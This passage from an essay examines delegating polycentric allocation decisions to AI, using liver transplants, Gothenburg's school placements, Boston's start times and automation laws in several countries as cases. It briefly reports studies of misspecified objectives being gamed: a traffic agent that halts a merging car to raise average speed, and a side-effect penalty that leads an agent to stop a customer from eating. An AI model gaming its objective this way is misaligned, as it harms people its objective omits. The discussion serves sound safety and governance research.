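Some patients disadvantaged by the score had another chance of a transplant, because it does not determine who receives every liver. When a donor dies after the heart stops, the transplant centre chooses the recipient. PSC Support, which represents people with a bile duct disease that often starts in early adulthood, calls this a lifeline because it gives doctors some scope to help patients the score disadvantages. The charity wants to keep this arrangement until a revised scheme has proved fair. Keeping part of a shared resource outside an AI's control could protect omitted interests in the same way, though the resource would do less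 good overall if the AI would have used that part better.

### Penalising side effects

Nobody can list every interest in advance, so some researchers would penalise an agent for changing things its objective doesn't mention. In the strictest version, the agent must leave omitted attributes exactly as they are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. But when attributes share a limit, this rule can prevent improvements. On the inherited rota, it would fix home visits at ten hours and leave the agent only two hours to arrange. The total would stay at 51.6, and the agent could not reach the rota worth 60.

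A milder version penalizes the agent for each hour it takes from home visits. Moving an hour to the other services adds about 5 to the agent's objective at the start, 2.5 at the even split, and just over 2 when home visits have almost nothing left. With a penalty of 2 the agent would still take every hour, and with a penalty of 5 it would take none. Only a penalty of 2.5 would stop it at the even split, which is the best rota, because another hour of home visits is worth 2.5 there. So the clinic could set the right penalty only if it already knew how much the interest it left out was worth.

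It would also have to decide what counts as no change. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing the world with how it would probably be if the AI had never existed. Without the AI, a manager at the clinic would have drawn up the rota herself, so the penalty would favour whatever rota she was likely to choose. If the penalty instead compares the world with its starting state, the agent may try to prevent changes that other people make. In a 2018 example from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, an agent beside a conveyor belt of sushi could keep things as they were by stopping a customer from eating.

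Krakovna and colleagues preferred to penalise an agent for making situations unreachable when they would otherwise have stayed possible. This works well for a robot that might break a vase while carrying a box, since it can go round the vase and still deliver the box. The penalty is much less useful for allocating a donor liver, because giving the liver to one patient is irreversible and so is the death of another patient who is still waiting.

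When the affected interests are only weakly coupled, an agent can often do its job without side effects. In a strongly polycentric problem, the agent helps some people by changing what is available to others, so a heavy penalty on side effects mostly preserves the existing allocation, including any unfairness in it.

### Learning what the objective left out

A better reply to the theorem is that an agent can learn about the interests its objective omits. It can ask people to compare options, observe what they do, accept corrections, and treat its objective as uncertain until it learns more. The robot in the model does none of this on its own, but a language model told to plan the clinic's rota might well point out that ending home visits was probably a mistake.

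Asking patients during the review of the liver scheme did reveal an omitted interest, their quality of life. But the charities accept that quality of life is hard to measure across different diseases, and PSC Support agrees with the review that validated tools are lacking. Asking patients can show that constant exhaustion matters, but not how many days of survival it should outweigh.

Observation can mislead an agent when its own decisions affect what it sees. If the clinic stops offering home visits, fewer people will request them, and the agent might conclude that demand has fallen.

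Deciding whom to consult is even harder when the affected group changes with the decision. Cutting home visits from four hours to three might leave relatives to cover the missing hour. Cutting them to one hour might send patients to hospital by ambulance, delaying help for people with no connection to the clinic. The agent should consult relatives about the first cut and people who may need an ambulance about the second. Likewise, an AI could consult Fuller's furniture maker only if it had already worked out that he might be affected.

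Even in whole hours, there are 91 ways to divide 12 hours among three services, and each could affect different outsiders. The agent could draft a few rotas, work out whom each would affect, ask those people and then revise. This should work if the knock-on effects shrink quickly with each revision. If every revision affects new people, the agent may have to stop before everyone affected by the final version has had a chance to respond.

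People whose interests an AI's objective leaves out may be able to complain afterwards. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for adult donor hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that the change followed pressure from doctors and families over children waiting five times longer than adults. Those children had people to speak for them, but someone whose ambulance arrives late is unlikely to trace the delay to a clinic's rota.

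### Whether greater capability helps

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the consequences of a badly specified objective to grow as AI becomes more capable. Their theorem doesn't measure capability, but the clinic example shows why they might be right. An agent too weak to move beyond the even split would produce the best rota, while a stronger one would go on to remove home visits. If the stronger agent also saved two hours by planning the nurses' work better, it would assign those hours to vaccinations and tests too.

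In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found this pattern in a traffic simulation, where cars share a road much as the clinic's services share nurses. They rewarded an AI-controlled car joining a motorway for the average speed of all the cars, although the real aim was short journeys. Smaller neural networks merged the car into the traffic, but larger ones stopped it before it joined. This raised the average speed because the more numerous cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but it made the stopped car's journey much longer.

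Other evidence is more mixed. Also in 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised language models against an imperfect stand-in for human preferences. As in the clinic, the true score rose and then fell, but larger language models did not overshoot more than smaller ones. Using a larger model as the stand-in gave better results.

A more capable AI is therefore likely to do more harm when it pursues a fixed, incomplete objective for a shared resource, at least once the easy improvements have run out. Using that capability to find out what the objective omits can reduce the harm. An agent might work out that frail patients are suffering without their visits, but this will help them only if the agent has some reason to act on what it knows, or if it tells someone who can change its objective.

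## What affected people can contest in a joint allocation

People who lose out in a joint allocation may appeal or ask for an explanation. But each person's result depends on everyone else's, so correcting one result can undo others.

Suppose three schools, North, Middle and South, have one free place each. Anna, Bilal and Clara all want North most and South least. If more than one of them wants the same place, it goes to the one with the shortest walk. The school authority has recorded Anna's walk to North as 5 km, but it is 1 km.

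| Pupil | Walk to North | Walk to Middle | Place with the error | Place after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 km, recorded as 5 km | 4 km | South | North |
| Bilal | 2 km | 2 km | North | Middle |
| Clara | 4 km | 3 km | Middle | South |

Anna appeals, and the authority gives her North. Bilal loses that place, but he lives closer to Middle than Clara does, so he takes her place there. Clara gets the place at South that Anna no longer needs. Anna's appeal has changed all three placements, although Bilal and Clara took no part in it and Clara may never have heard of Anna.

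The authority could instead add an extra desk at North for Anna. Bilal and Clara would keep their places, and the place at South would stay empty. A hospital usually can't add another intensive care bed when its last one is taken.

An error can also hurt someone who sees no sign of it. Suppose Anna lives 5 km from North, but the authority has recorded 1 km. The allocation in the last column is then wrong, and Clara should have had Middle. If she asks why she didn't get it, the authority can truthfully reply that Bilal lives closer. Everything in Clara's file is correct, and so is Bilal's distance, but he needed Middle only because the error about Anna kept him from getting North.

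### What an explanation would have to contain

Fuller asked whether a person's part in a decision keeps its meaning. For Clara, that depends on what the authority tells her. Most explanations of a refusal are about the person refused, who may have earned too much or applied too late, but Clara's refusal depends mainly on other people's claims. Under a rule like this one, the authority can summarise those claims as a cut-off for each school, which is the longest walk of anyone who got in. Clara would learn that Middle's cut-off was 2 km and that her own walk is 3 km. She could then check her distance and see how large a mistake would have to be to change the result.

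Knowing the cut-off would not help Clara find the error about Anna, though. Without that error, the cut-off would have been 3 km and Clara would have got in. To contest the cut-off, she would need to follow the chain from Bilal to Anna that led to it. The authority can describe the chain without names, but it can't give her the addresses of the people in it to check. An adequate explanation would therefore include the rule, the facts recorded about Clara, the cut-off, the claims that produced it, and the result of an independent check of the records she can't see.

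Some allocations have no cut-offs. If an AI picks the timetable with the best total score for a whole city, officials can't explain one school's 7:15 start by pointing to a single rival. The most useful explanation is the best timetable in which that school starts at 8:30, with a list of who would have been worse off and by how much. Parents could argue about that comparison. Producing it means solving the whole problem again for each request, which software can do but officials with a spreadsheet hardly could.

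### Wrong distances in Gothenburg

In spring 2020, the Swedish city of Gothenburg used an algorithm for the first time to place pupils in its schools. Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher and former lawyer whose son was among the pupils, describes this in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025). The algorithm made the kind of joint allocation that a city might now give to an AI agent, although few people would call it AI, because it was simple and did not learn from data.

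Under Swedish law, pupils should get the school their parents choose unless this would deprive another child of a place near home. Cities that rank pupils by distance must use the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg's system used straight-line distance instead, although a wide river runs through the city. About a hundred children from the Majorna district got places across the river, which they could reach only by a combination of tram, bus and boat. The system also gave parents' choices too little weight and had the wrong addresses for some schools, and four children from the same block ended up in four different schools.

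About 12,000 pupils were due for a place that year, according to the city's announcement *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020). Its preliminary figures show that the share who got their first choice fell from 88% to 78%. The share who got none of their choices rose from 4% to 13%, even though parents could now list five schools instead of three. Parents lodged about 875 appeals.

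It is unclear how many children the errors affected. Stockholm School of Economics' *AI and Algorithms in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), an announcement of a talk by Kronblad, reports over 1,000 wrong placements. In an article for the think tank FEPS (2025), Kronblad writes that about 700 children had to spend all their lower secondary years in the wrong school. She explains that each child wrongly sent across the river took a place from a child who lived there, who then had to go elsewhere. An exact count would require rerunning the whole allocation correctly, and even that might not settle the number, because many different allocations could have been lawful.

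The school authority soon admitted that it had broken the city's limits on distance, and offered closer schools to the pupils it had placed too far away. It promised that nobody would lose a place they wanted to keep, which amounts to adding a desk at North for Anna. This helped the pupils with the longest journeys but left the rest of the allocation unchanged. It also raised a new question of fairness. According to Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020), an outside review found that extra capacity at particular schools may have given some pupils special treatment. The reviewers also found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on case officers, although in none of the cases they sampled had this led to a wrong placement.

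### The lawsuit over the code

Kronblad sued the city in May 2020. She asked the administrative court to rule on the legality of the code and the process around it, rather than to give her son a different school. A win would have invalidated all the placements. Her evidence was an analysis of where pupils had gone, from which she worked out how the system must have assigned them. She had asked the city for the code in about 20 emails but never received it.

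The city replied that officials had made the decisions and the system had only supported them. This mattered because Swedish municipalities could not yet fully automate such decisions. The city offered no evidence, but the court held that Kronblad had to prove that software rather than officials had made the placements. It dismissed her case without looking at the algorithm. Two higher courts refused to hear her appeal.

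While her case was before the second of them, the city's auditors published a report that supported her account. Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021) records that they gave the school board their most serious grade of criticism. Kronblad reports that the auditors found the authority had ignored warnings from head teachers and the software's developers about the straight lines. Staff had made only a few spot checks before sending out the decisions, partly because managers feared that staff might be tempted to change individual placements. The fear was reasonable, since changing one placement by hand displaces another child, but the authority should have responded by correcting the code and running it again before sending out the decisions.

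Kronblad thinks the court should have asked for the algorithm itself, or required the city to prove that its system was lawful. The example of the three pupils supports her. Someone appealing a refund decision usually knows the facts of her case, but in a joint allocation the authority holds nearly all the facts that matter. But shifting the burden of proof could let any disappointed parent make the city defend 12,000 placements. A court could limit this by shifting the burden only when a claimant shows a pattern that the lawful rule would be unlikely to produce, such as a large group of children placed across a river.

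### Start times in Boston

Boston's schools had a different problem, because the software appears to have done what officials asked. In 2017 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) redesigned the city's school bus routes and then chose new start times for its schools. Each school's start time affects the cost of busing students to other schools, since one bus can serve several schools only if they start at different times. The district wanted teenagers to start later so they could sleep more, and younger children to get home earlier. It also wanted to spend less on buses and to spread the good start times fairly among racial groups.

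According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The district would have saved $12 million a year. But 85% of schools would have had to change their times, with a median change of one hour.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, describes the reaction in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Parents objected that children would lose sleep, that families would have to pay for more after-school care, and that siblings would have up to three different bus schedules. Others said that teenagers would finish too late for jobs and sports. More than 8,000 people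 signed a petition. The school committee had approved the policy on 6 December 2017, and the superintendent withdrew the start times on 22 December. He said they had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended, according to the Boston broadcaster WGBH (2017). The district kept the new bus routes.

Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) reports that the district pointed to 18 months of outreach and 17 meetings before the decision. But Goodman writes that the meetings had not made clear how the changes would affect pupils' days, and that families could not try the model themselves. When a problem is strongly polycentric, agreement on the aims is weak evidence that people will accept the allocation, because a parent can sincerely support more sleep for teenagers and still oppose a 7:15 start for her six-year-old.

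The failures in the two cities came from different places.

| Source of failure | Gothenburg | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Measured straight lines and used some wrong addresses | No known fault |
| Objective | Gave parents' choices too little weight | Gave too little weight to keeping start times stable |
| Process | Officials ignored warnings, checked few placements and withheld the code | Families saw their own start times late and couldn't test alternatives |

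Gothenburg's use of straight-line distances was more a bad instruction than a bug, since the developers had warned against it. It counts as a software failure only because the code did not follow the legal rule.

Boston's objective would have been fairly easy to change. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) describes a method that makes the largest change at any school as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Using it would probably have spared some families a shift of more than two hours. But it measures harm by each school's change in minutes, so it would not account for a parent with three children on three schedules. Goodman adds that more stability would have meant less equity, a tradeoff no method can avoid.

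Parents in Gothenburg could argue from a legal rule, but they lacked the code and data they needed to prove that the city had broken it. In Boston no rule entitled any school to start at 8:30, so parents could only explain how a 7:15 start would affect them, much as each museum could only explain why it would like the Renoir. The Boston parents won because together they could reject the whole plan. That kind of power favours people who are good at organising, and the MIT team noticed that most critics at one large protest came from wealthier parts of the city, though two civil rights organisations also opposed the plan. Teenagers who would have started later under the plan kept their early start times.

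### When correcting bias is itself polycentric

In *Polycentrism, not polemics?* (Teo, 2025), Sue Anne Teo, a legal scholar at Lund University, applies Fuller's idea to a different kind of complaint, that an AI system is biased. She argues that correcting bias is a polycentric problem because a measure that helps one group can harm another. One of her subjects is software that detects hate speech.

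Suppose a platform's filter wrongly removes 8% of harmless posts in a certain dialect but only 2% of other harmless posts. The platform makes the filter less strict, which cuts the 8% to 4%, but the filter now misses 20% of abusive posts instead of 10%, and many of the additional missed posts target a religious minority. If the dialect's speakers sue, the court will hear about posts that the platform should have left up. Members of the minority are not parties to the case, and a ruling that satisfies the speakers may increase abuse of the minority.

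Teo concludes that it is not enough for each protected group to assert its rights against the system's owner. Legal requirements, the system's accuracy, and its commercial or public purpose all constrain one another. She wants organisations to assess a system's effects on human rights before deploying it, which includes deciding which groups it affects, which kinds of error matter, and what error rate is acceptable for each group. She thinks these assessments can manage bias but not eliminate it, and that they must be combined with transparency and other forms of accountability.

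Better data may reduce errors for every group instead of moving them from one group to another. Teo's argument is therefore strongest for the errors that remain when nobody knows how to make the system more accurate overall.

An assessment in advance would have helped in Gothenburg, where counting the pupils placed beyond the city's distance limits would have shown that something was wrong. The evidence from Boston is less encouraging. Officials there compared the effects on racial groups beforehand and found that about 54% of students in each group would start between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old times, the highest share for any group was 39%, among white students. The civil rights organisations still objected, because poorer households would find it harder to adjust to new times, which the comparison had not measured.

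### What judges can correct

In his lecture *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), Lord Sales, a judge of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, considers how courts should respond to automated government. He separates the values behind public law, such as dignity and transparency, from the legal tests that put them into practice. One of those values is that people are responsible agents who should have a chance to take part in decisions about them. Automation can support some values, for instance by treating like cases alike and leaving a record for later review. But it can be too rigid for unusual cases, produce decisions that officials can't explain, and repeat an unlawful rule on a huge scale. Sales thinks no single form of regulation can deal with all these problems, and expects courts to fill some of the gaps.

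He discusses two English cases from 2020. In *Johnson*, the government calculated a welfare benefit from the wages received in each monthly period. Some people were paid early when payday fell on a weekend, so the system counted two salaries in one month and cut their benefit. The government defended the rule as necessary for automating millions of awards, but the Court of Appeal held that it was irrational. In *Bridges*, about facial recognition cameras in South Wales, the same court held that the police had not made sure the software was free of unacceptable racial bias.

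*Johnson* shows that judges can correct an automated rule that affects many people, but the claims in that case depended little on one another, since paying one claimant correctly did not take money from another. A similar ruling against Gothenburg would have moved children out of schools where they had already started. *Bridges* is more useful for joint allocations because it required the police to look for a fault before anyone had proved one. That duty concerns discrimination, though, so it would not necessarily cover a mistake about distances.

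Sales also points out that British public bodies must give a court all relevant material that explains a decision. A claimant in Kronblad's position might therefore have done better in London, if someone at the authority understood the system well enough to explain it.

Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* argues nearly the opposite. It holds that once people have settled the principle for allocating a resource, automated procedures will almost always apply it better than officials can. It argues that some individual rights, such as the right to have one's case judged on its merits, should then give way to checks on how the government bought the system, whether it works, and whom it is likely to affect.

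This argument has some force for joint allocations, because a hearing about one child would probably not have exposed the use of straight-line distances. But parents in Gothenburg noticed the problem within days by comparing their children's placements, after officials had done nothing when the developers raised it. So individual rights to information can be worth keeping even where individual appeals can't repair the allocation. Boston also had not settled its principle when it ran the software, since families still disagreed about how much disruption a fairer timetable was worth.

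### Whether AI could give more people a say

Goodman thinks Boston might have done better with a "due process tool" that showed how a change for one family or neighbourhood would affect everyone else. The team behind the Boston plan later built something similar for San Francisco. UVA Darden, the business school where one of the team now works, describes a spreadsheet in which officials ticked the conditions they cared about and saw the best timetables that met them. A new timetable took tens of seconds to produce, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. San Francisco adopted new school times in April 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year on buses. A survey of elementary-school parents and staff a year later suggested that a majority approved.

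The comparison with Boston is imperfect because a state law was about to force San Francisco to change its school start times anyway, and the pandemic had already disrupted everyone's routines. The article also describes policymakers using the tool, so it is better evidence about helping officials explore a problem than about giving parents a say.

A language model could make such a tool usable by people who don't think in terms of constraints. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested this on a smaller version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools, three possible start times and 59,049 timetables. They had language models play principals, parents and other interested people. Each simulated person had a hidden formula for scoring timetables but described their wishes in ordinary words. An AI agent with access to a solver then tried to find the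 timetable that person would score highest.

In nearly 3,500 conversations, the agents found the best timetable 65% of the time, compared with 17% when they had only one exchange. The gap appeared even though the simulated people tried to give all the relevant information at the start. Seeing a concrete proposal seems to prompt people, at least simulated ones, to mention wishes that a questionnaire would miss. Real parents might be less patient or change their minds.

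But each conversation served one person. If a principal and a bus coordinator each preferred a different timetable, the city could still use only one. Drossman and colleagues show how AI might learn what each person wants, but a joint allocation also requires choosing one outcome for everyone.

AI can also collect views on a much larger scale. In 2025 the Scottish Government used Consult, a tool built by British civil servants, to sort more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures, and the British government reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did. Sales is wary of the broader trend and warns that chatbots can create an illusion of responsiveness when nobody is considering what people write. A list of themes has a related weakness in a polycentric problem. "Parents want later start times" could be the most common theme in a consultation, but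 officials still couldn't tell from it which schools should start early so that the others can start late.

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the best-known experiment on AI mediation, which tried to bring people's views closer together using a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a public question, the AI drafted a group statement, the members criticised it, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

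Agreeing on a statement is much easier than giving up a school place. A group might unanimously endorse "short journeys matter most" and then disagree as soon as the members learned whose journey would be long. Boston's meetings suggest this is a real danger. Mediation could still help a city choose its objective before anyone knows who will gain, for example by getting parents to agree on the longest acceptable change in start times. To test whether it also helps with the allocation itself, researchers would have to give real people conflicting claims to something scarce.

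There is probably enough computing power to answer each family individually. If 50,000 families each asked what it would take to give their child's school a later start, and each answer took 20 seconds, a hundred computers could finish in under three hours. Each family would then know what other people would lose if its request were granted, and would have something specific to contest. But each answer would be calculated as if the other 49,999 requests had been refused, and granting even a few hundred of them could make the remaining answers wrong.

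## Polycentricity compared with other limits on AI autonomy

Someone wrongly displaced by a joint allocation may never find out why, so it is tempting to keep such decisions away from AI altogether. A rule based on polycentricity could take three forms:

1. Nobody may delegate polycentric decisions to AI.
2. Polycentricity counts against delegation, alongside other considerations.
3. People may delegate polycentric decisions, but only with extra safeguards.

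The best argument for a ban on delegating polycentric problems to AI is that people can't easily rationalize exceptions to it. Without a ban, a hospital that is short of staff will find reasons why its own agent is safe. If the agent makes mistakes, they will spread to patients who can't trace their source, so the hospital may not learn that it was wrong. The main objection is that a ban would forbid some of the work that software does best. A kidney exchange coordinator who had to match pairs by hand could easily leave two patients without transplants.

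The second version is based on how coupling makes other faults worse. An auditor has more trouble finding a hidden preference among 40 linked placements than in a choice between two patients, and the clinic's incomplete objective did harm only because its services shared nurses. But coupling is also why a solver can do better than a person, so it sometimes counts in favour of delegation. This version also doesn't specify how much weight coupling should have, which was part of the problem with the old Canadian test for deference.

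The third version doesn't require anyone to settle whether AI handles coupling worse than people do. It also reduces the harm from misjudging the degree of coupling, since a needless review is far less serious than a missed transplant. Its weakness is that safeguards can become formalities, and a hospital that has completed them all may feel entitled to delegate a decision it should have kept.

### Six cases

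All three versions sort decisions by how coupled they are, so they can be compared with what people already think about automating particular decisions.

| Decision | What interacts | Coupling | Common view of automating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling meetings | Moving one meeting frees or blocks people and rooms for others | High | Safe |
| Traffic signals | A longer green light sends more cars to the next junction | High | Safe and long established |
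| Hospital beds | Each placement changes which beds suit the other patients | High | Acceptable if staff stay in charge |
| City budget | Projects share money and alter each other's value | High | Software may calculate, but elected councillors should decide |
| Criminal sentencing | Partners in one crime should get comparable sentences | Usually low | Unsuitable |
| Lethal force | Sometimes almost nothing, as when a guard decides whether to shoot one intruder | Can be low | Unsuitable |

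A ban would rule out traffic signals and meeting schedulers, which hardly worry anyone, and would not cover sentencing or machines that kill people. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold high enough to allow traffic signals would also allow sentencing. The second version ranks the same cases in the wrong order. The third would require safeguards, perhaps only an undo button, for a meeting scheduler, but none for a machine that kills people. Polycentricity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for refusing to delegate a decision.

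A decision can have terrible consequences without depending on any other decision. A defender of the test could argue that the last two cases are more polycentric than they look, because a prison sentence affects the prisoner's children and a shooting may provoke retaliation, but those effects don't make the decisions depend on others. Some sentencing decisions do interact, since in a full prison system one prisoner takes a place that another can't have. Still, few people would accept an AI judge even in a country with empty prisons and a single defendant.

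A better reply to the objection that non-polycentric decisions can also be off limits to AI is that the polycentricity test was never supposed to explain every limit. A decision can pass the test and still be unsuitable for delegation for other reasons. Lethal force, for example, may be off limits because nobody can undo a death, or because only a person can take responsibility for killing someone.

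On the other charge, the defender could say that coupling does count against automating traffic signals but that low stakes and easy correction outweigh it. We can test this by comparing one isolated junction with twenty linked ones, keeping everything else the same. If coupling counted against delegation, engineers should trust software less with the twenty. But they most want software there, because nobody could retime twenty junctions by hand every few minutes. The comparison is less clear for hospital beds. Stronger coupling gives a good agent a bigger advantage over a tired bed manager, but also more ways to harm a patient whom nobody is watching, so the second version of the rule will be right in only some hospitals.

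### Legal discretion in Germany and Austria

German law instead tests whether the official has a choice. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect on 1 January 2017 (Ludwigs and Velling), lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum* (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). *Ermessen* is discretion over what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to waive a fee. A *Beurteilungsspielraum* is a margin of judgement in applying a vague standard, such as an examiner has in marking an oral exam.

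Broadcasting fees meet this test. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows the regional broadcaster to issue fee notices automatically, on the same condition. Unusual cases also have some protection. The version in a document of the Landtag Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, requires authorities that automate decisions to consider relevant facts a person gives them that the automatic process would miss.

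The discretion test would rule out fully automating a city budget or a criminal sentence, if it applied to them. But it misses coupling in decisions that follow a fixed rule. If a law gave each school place to whoever had the shortest walk, officials would have no discretion, so the test would let a machine place every pupil. One wrong distance could still put Anna, Bilal and Clara all in the wrong schools. The test also stops a machine from deciding whether to waive one household's late fee, even though that decision affects no other household's fee. And it applies only to full automation, so an authority can avoid it by having an official sign whatever the system proposes. Gothenburg defended its school placements by saying that officials had made the decisions.

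Some legislatures are moving away from the discretion test. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that Bavaria's parliament has passed a law that lets AI make discretionary decisions too, in principle in any administrative procedure. Florian Herrmann, the minister in charge of the state chancellery, named grants, public procurement, the licensing of markets and simple building permits as the most sensible first uses. He argued that courts overturn human decisions too. The Greens called the law a blank cheque and wanted people to decide wherever experience and tact matter, and a Social Democrat predicted a flood of lawsuits. In the reported debate, neither side distinguished coupled decisions from separate ones. Herrmann's list contains both, since a grant from a fixed fund leaves less for the next applicant, while one garage permit usually has no effect on another.

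Austria used to require a person to approve every formal administrative decision. On 23 September 2026 its National Council voted to let authorities issue written decisions automatically, using either fixed rules or AI (Cornelißen, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, 2026). The new section 18a of the General Administrative Procedure Act was to take effect once promulgated, and observers expected the upper house to agree. The government's examples were fee notices and general grants. *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026) adds that the law covers benefits granted without an application, modelled on Austria's automatic family allowance.

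The German federal Act is under revision. In June 2026 the federal government planned to put a bill before the cabinet by the end of the year (Bundesregierung, 2026). By late November the interior ministry had a draft. *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* (2026) reports that the draft would introduce deemed approval for businesses after three months, which means approval without a decision by either a human or a machine.

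### Listed uses in the EU

The European Union's AI Act instead lists high-risk uses in Annex III, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", systems that assign pupils to schools, systems that help judges apply the law to facts, and safety components in road traffic management. The Act allows these uses but requires developers and users to meet standards on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. This works like the third version of the polycentricity rule, except that the requirements apply because a use is listed rather than because it is polycentric. A separate article bans some practices outright.

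The requirements for Annex III do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the first set of amendments to the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. They postponed the requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a system already on the market by then has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later. The Act as adopted in 2024 was stricter about systems meant for public authorities, requiring even those already on the market to comply by 2 August 2030.

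A list is easier to apply than a measure of coupling, because a hospital knows whether it has bought a triage system. But the list classifies software by its purpose, and hospital triage involves two decisions. The list clearly covers a tool that rates how urgently patients in an emergency department need care. It is less clear whether it covers an agent that routinely moves patients between ordinary wards, although that agent faces the more polycentric problem. The list omits city budgets. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't cover an AI that fires missiles, although it does cover one that helps a judge. It also wouldn't cover a simple program that only follows rules people have written, which may well describe Gothenburg's program.

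### Carrying out policy and designing it

*A Tale of Two Automated States* (Bello y Villarino, 2023) distinguishes AI that carries out a policy from AI that helps design one. When a system carries out policy, officials can test it beforehand, and each person it affects can complain and have someone compare the result with what an official would have done. A system that helps design policy may do something no official could, so there is nothing to compare it with. People must then control it through the objectives they give it and what they do with its suggestions.

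His example of a system that could move from carrying out policy to designing it is VioGén, which Spain uses to assess the risk that a victim of gender-based violence will be attacked again. VioGén rates each woman separately, and once an official accepts the rating, she receives a set level of protection. A system could use the same data to divide police surveillance, housing and educational programmes among all the women, and each woman's protection would then depend on the others' risk. In this case, the move to designing policy would also turn separate decisions into a polycentric problem.

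The two changes don't always occur together. Assigning tonight's beds under agreed priorities carries out a policy but is highly polycentric, while deciding whether to lower the voting age is a policy choice with hardly any coupling. The distinction is more useful for identifying where elected officials need to stay involved than where mistakes will spread.

Bello y Villarino also describes a failure that comes from dividing up the design work. One AI system recommends how much a tax authority should spend on catching fraud, and another recommends how much to spend on advertising that encourages people to pay. If each recommends €6 million and the authority has €10 million, it can't follow both recommendations, even though each may be right on its own. The authority would need one system that makes both recommendations together.

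### Reversibility and checking

The remaining tests are whether people can undo a decision and whether they can tell that it was wrong. The table shows which decisions would call for caution under each test.

| Decision | Discretion | EU high-risk list | Policy design | Hard to reverse | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | No | No | No | No | No |
| Traffic signals | No | Safety components | No | No | No |
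| Hospital beds | Yes | Emergency triage | No | In intensive care | Partly |
| City budget | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Sentencing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lethal force | Yes | Not if military | No | Yes | In the time available |

Reversibility as a test matches common opinion well. It passes the first two cases and flags the last two, since nobody can give back years in prison. But whether a decision is reversible depends partly on its coupling with other decisions. A hospital can easily move a patient back to her old ward, unless someone else is in that bed. In Gothenburg, each school placement could have been changed on paper, but by the time parents understood what had gone wrong, other children had started at the schools. Anyone using this test should therefore ask how long the whole allocation stays reversible, which may be much less time than any single part does.

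People must also be able to use their power to reverse an AI's decisions. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that overriding an AI must not require abilities beyond those of the people meant to override it. A hospital may have an off switch for the AI agent that assigns its beds, but staff will be afraid to press it if nobody there has assigned beds by hand for three years.

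Ease of checking is a complicated test because a plan can be easy to check in one way and hard in another. A program can quickly tell whether a hospital's bed plan puts two patients in one bed. Showing that no better plan exists may require a solver, and no program can show that the hospital chose the right priorities. Some tightly coupled problems are among the easiest to check. For example, anyone with the medical data can confirm that each proposed kidney exchange is compatible, even if the set of exchanges was hard to find. Sentencing is hard to check even though the judge has only one case to decide, because people disagree about what would make the sentence correct.

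### Rules borrowed from administrative law

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws five lessons about delegating to AI from the way American law handles delegation to expert government agencies. AI companies and regulators may increasingly ask AI systems to help control other AI systems, for instance by deciding which models need closer testing. The companies and regulators would know less than the systems they oversee and couldn't be sure the systems had the same aims. Legislatures and courts face the same two problems with agencies.

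First, overseeing an agency involves a tradeoff, because too much interference wastes its expertise and too little lets it pursue its own ends. Second, delegation should be for limited purposes. The United States Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and has to be very explicit before an agency may settle a question of major importance. By analogy, people might keep decisions about critical risk thresholds or the military's use of autonomous AI for themselves, or let AI help with them only under close instruction.

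The third lesson is that overseers can check a process when they can't judge the result. Courts ask whether an agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, and don't accept reasons invented afterwards. Fourth, the public should have a chance to comment, partly because the people affected often know things the agency doesn't. An AI would have to give reasoned responses to their comments. The last lesson is that relying on someone more competent isn't always a mistake.

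Caputo applies these ideas to three tasks. An AI could research where to set the threshold for a full risk evaluation, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject its proposal. An AI could also allocate the limited staff and computing power that a company uses for red-teaming, which means looking for dangerous behaviour in its own models. The third task is deciding how much computing power each user gets. Caputo thinks users might need enforceable rights to AI access if it becomes essential to daily life, like the procedural protections for people who receive welfare benefits.

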